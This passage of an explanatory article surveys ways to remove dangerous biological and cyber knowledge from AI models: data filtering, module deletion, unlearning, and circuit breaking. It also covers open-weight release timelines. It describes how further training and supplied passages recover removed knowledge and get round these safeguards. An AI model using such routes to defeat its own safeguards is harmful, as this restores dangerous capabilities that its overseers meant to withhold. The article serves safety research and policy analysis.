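According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes the same research, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Deletion also held up about as well as filtering under further training. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text in each subject, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products and is not sure it ever will.

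### Why unlearning is less reliable

Filtering and GRAM both have to begin before the model learns the dangerous material. If a tripwire evaluation reveals a problem in a finished model, the developer would have to train a new one to use either method. Unlearning is meant to avoid retraining by altering the existing weights so that the model loses the knowledge.

The main difficulty is that the knowledge usually comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which modest further training recovered more than 88 per cent of what leading methods had supposedly removed. Further training for an unrelated purpose can also restore the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites research concluding that existing methods mostly hide knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning is therefore more like storing centrifuges under seal, as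 Iran did, than destroying them.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text and was among the most resistant methods in earlier tests. The two worked about equally well at first, but further training quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking. Some newer methods simulate the changes an attacker might make to the weights and train the model to withstand them. This may make the knowledge harder to recover, but researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well unlearning works, so developers should not rely on it alone.

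Unlearning is more useful when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders then have few opportunities to train the model further. Developers can also combine it with filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, models with both safeguards held up better against most attacks than models with only one.

### What a model can look up or work out

A model can still use a fact that has been removed from it if someone supplies that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the filtered models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The models did well when they had the passage. Circuit breaking made them worse at using it, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage. Many current models can search the web, so they can often find such passages themselves.

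The paper argues in reply that a person who can find the passage may not need the model. That is true of a single fact, but less so of a long project, where the model could find 50 papers, identify which of them conflict and explain what to do when an experiment fails. Filtering would still help with knowledge that is hard to find, and a company could let only trusted users reach sensitive sources through its search tool.

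A capable model might also infer what was left out of its training data. Most of the science behind a biological weapon is ordinary biology, which developers want to keep because doctors and researchers need it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to reason through a hard scientific problem, so their failure to recover the missing knowledge is weak evidence about what a leading model could do. Models that can run experiments or learn from their own work could recover even more of it.

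Coding is even harder to separate. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, but a model has to recognise flaws in software to repair them, and an attacker needs the same skill. GRAM had a cybersecurity module, but a model that is bad at predicting text about security may still be good at reading code. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

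Filtering may not change a model's behaviour either. Other researchers found that models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request.

Removal is therefore most promising for narrow, specialised knowledge, such as the details of particular pathogens, and least promising for hacking, where the danger comes from a general skill that customers pay for.

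### Why open weights change the choice

Classifiers and account monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers, and because nobody can recall the copies, even quick detection of misuse doesn't let the developer stop it. Any protection has to be inside the model before release. The same is true if someone steals a closed model's weights, which is a good reason for closed developers to filter their training data too.

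Outsiders cannot easily check whether developers filter dangerous knowledge from their training data. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model in 2025. But Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about their data. When *Deep Ignorance* was published, no major developer had disclosed exactly what it removed or measured what difference that made.

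Open-weight models are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. This lag gives governments and developers some time to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. Recent estimates vary:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
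| Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* | GLM-5.3, on hacking | 6–7 months |

Raschka measures the lag between open and closed models by how long ago the best closed model had the score that an open one reaches now. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, does the same for hacking. The lag may be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of three to six months in September, which could rise to about nine for Chinese developers. These developers make most of the strongest open-weight models. They now find it harder to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies are getting better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

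On these figures, defenders have roughly three to nine months. If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model as good at hacking as Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September, could appear around March or April 2027. Until then, defenders can use the closed models to find and fix flaws in their software, if the classifiers don't block them.

The lag leaves much less time for filtering, which has to happen before training. If a large training run takes four to six months, as Fithian estimates for Astra, an open developer six months behind would have to choose its filter almost as soon as the closed model appeared. One three months behind would already have started training. Open developers would therefore need to filter for dangers they expect, before anyone has seen them in a closed model.

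Governments could also try to discourage people from using unfiltered open models. @IT reports that in July 2026 the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and that 235 companies signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Such a ban would affect law-abiding companies, including some that use open models for defence, as Hugging Face did, but would do little about a criminal who had already downloaded the weights. Voluntary filtering has a similar weakness, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge can use a model from a developer that did not filter.
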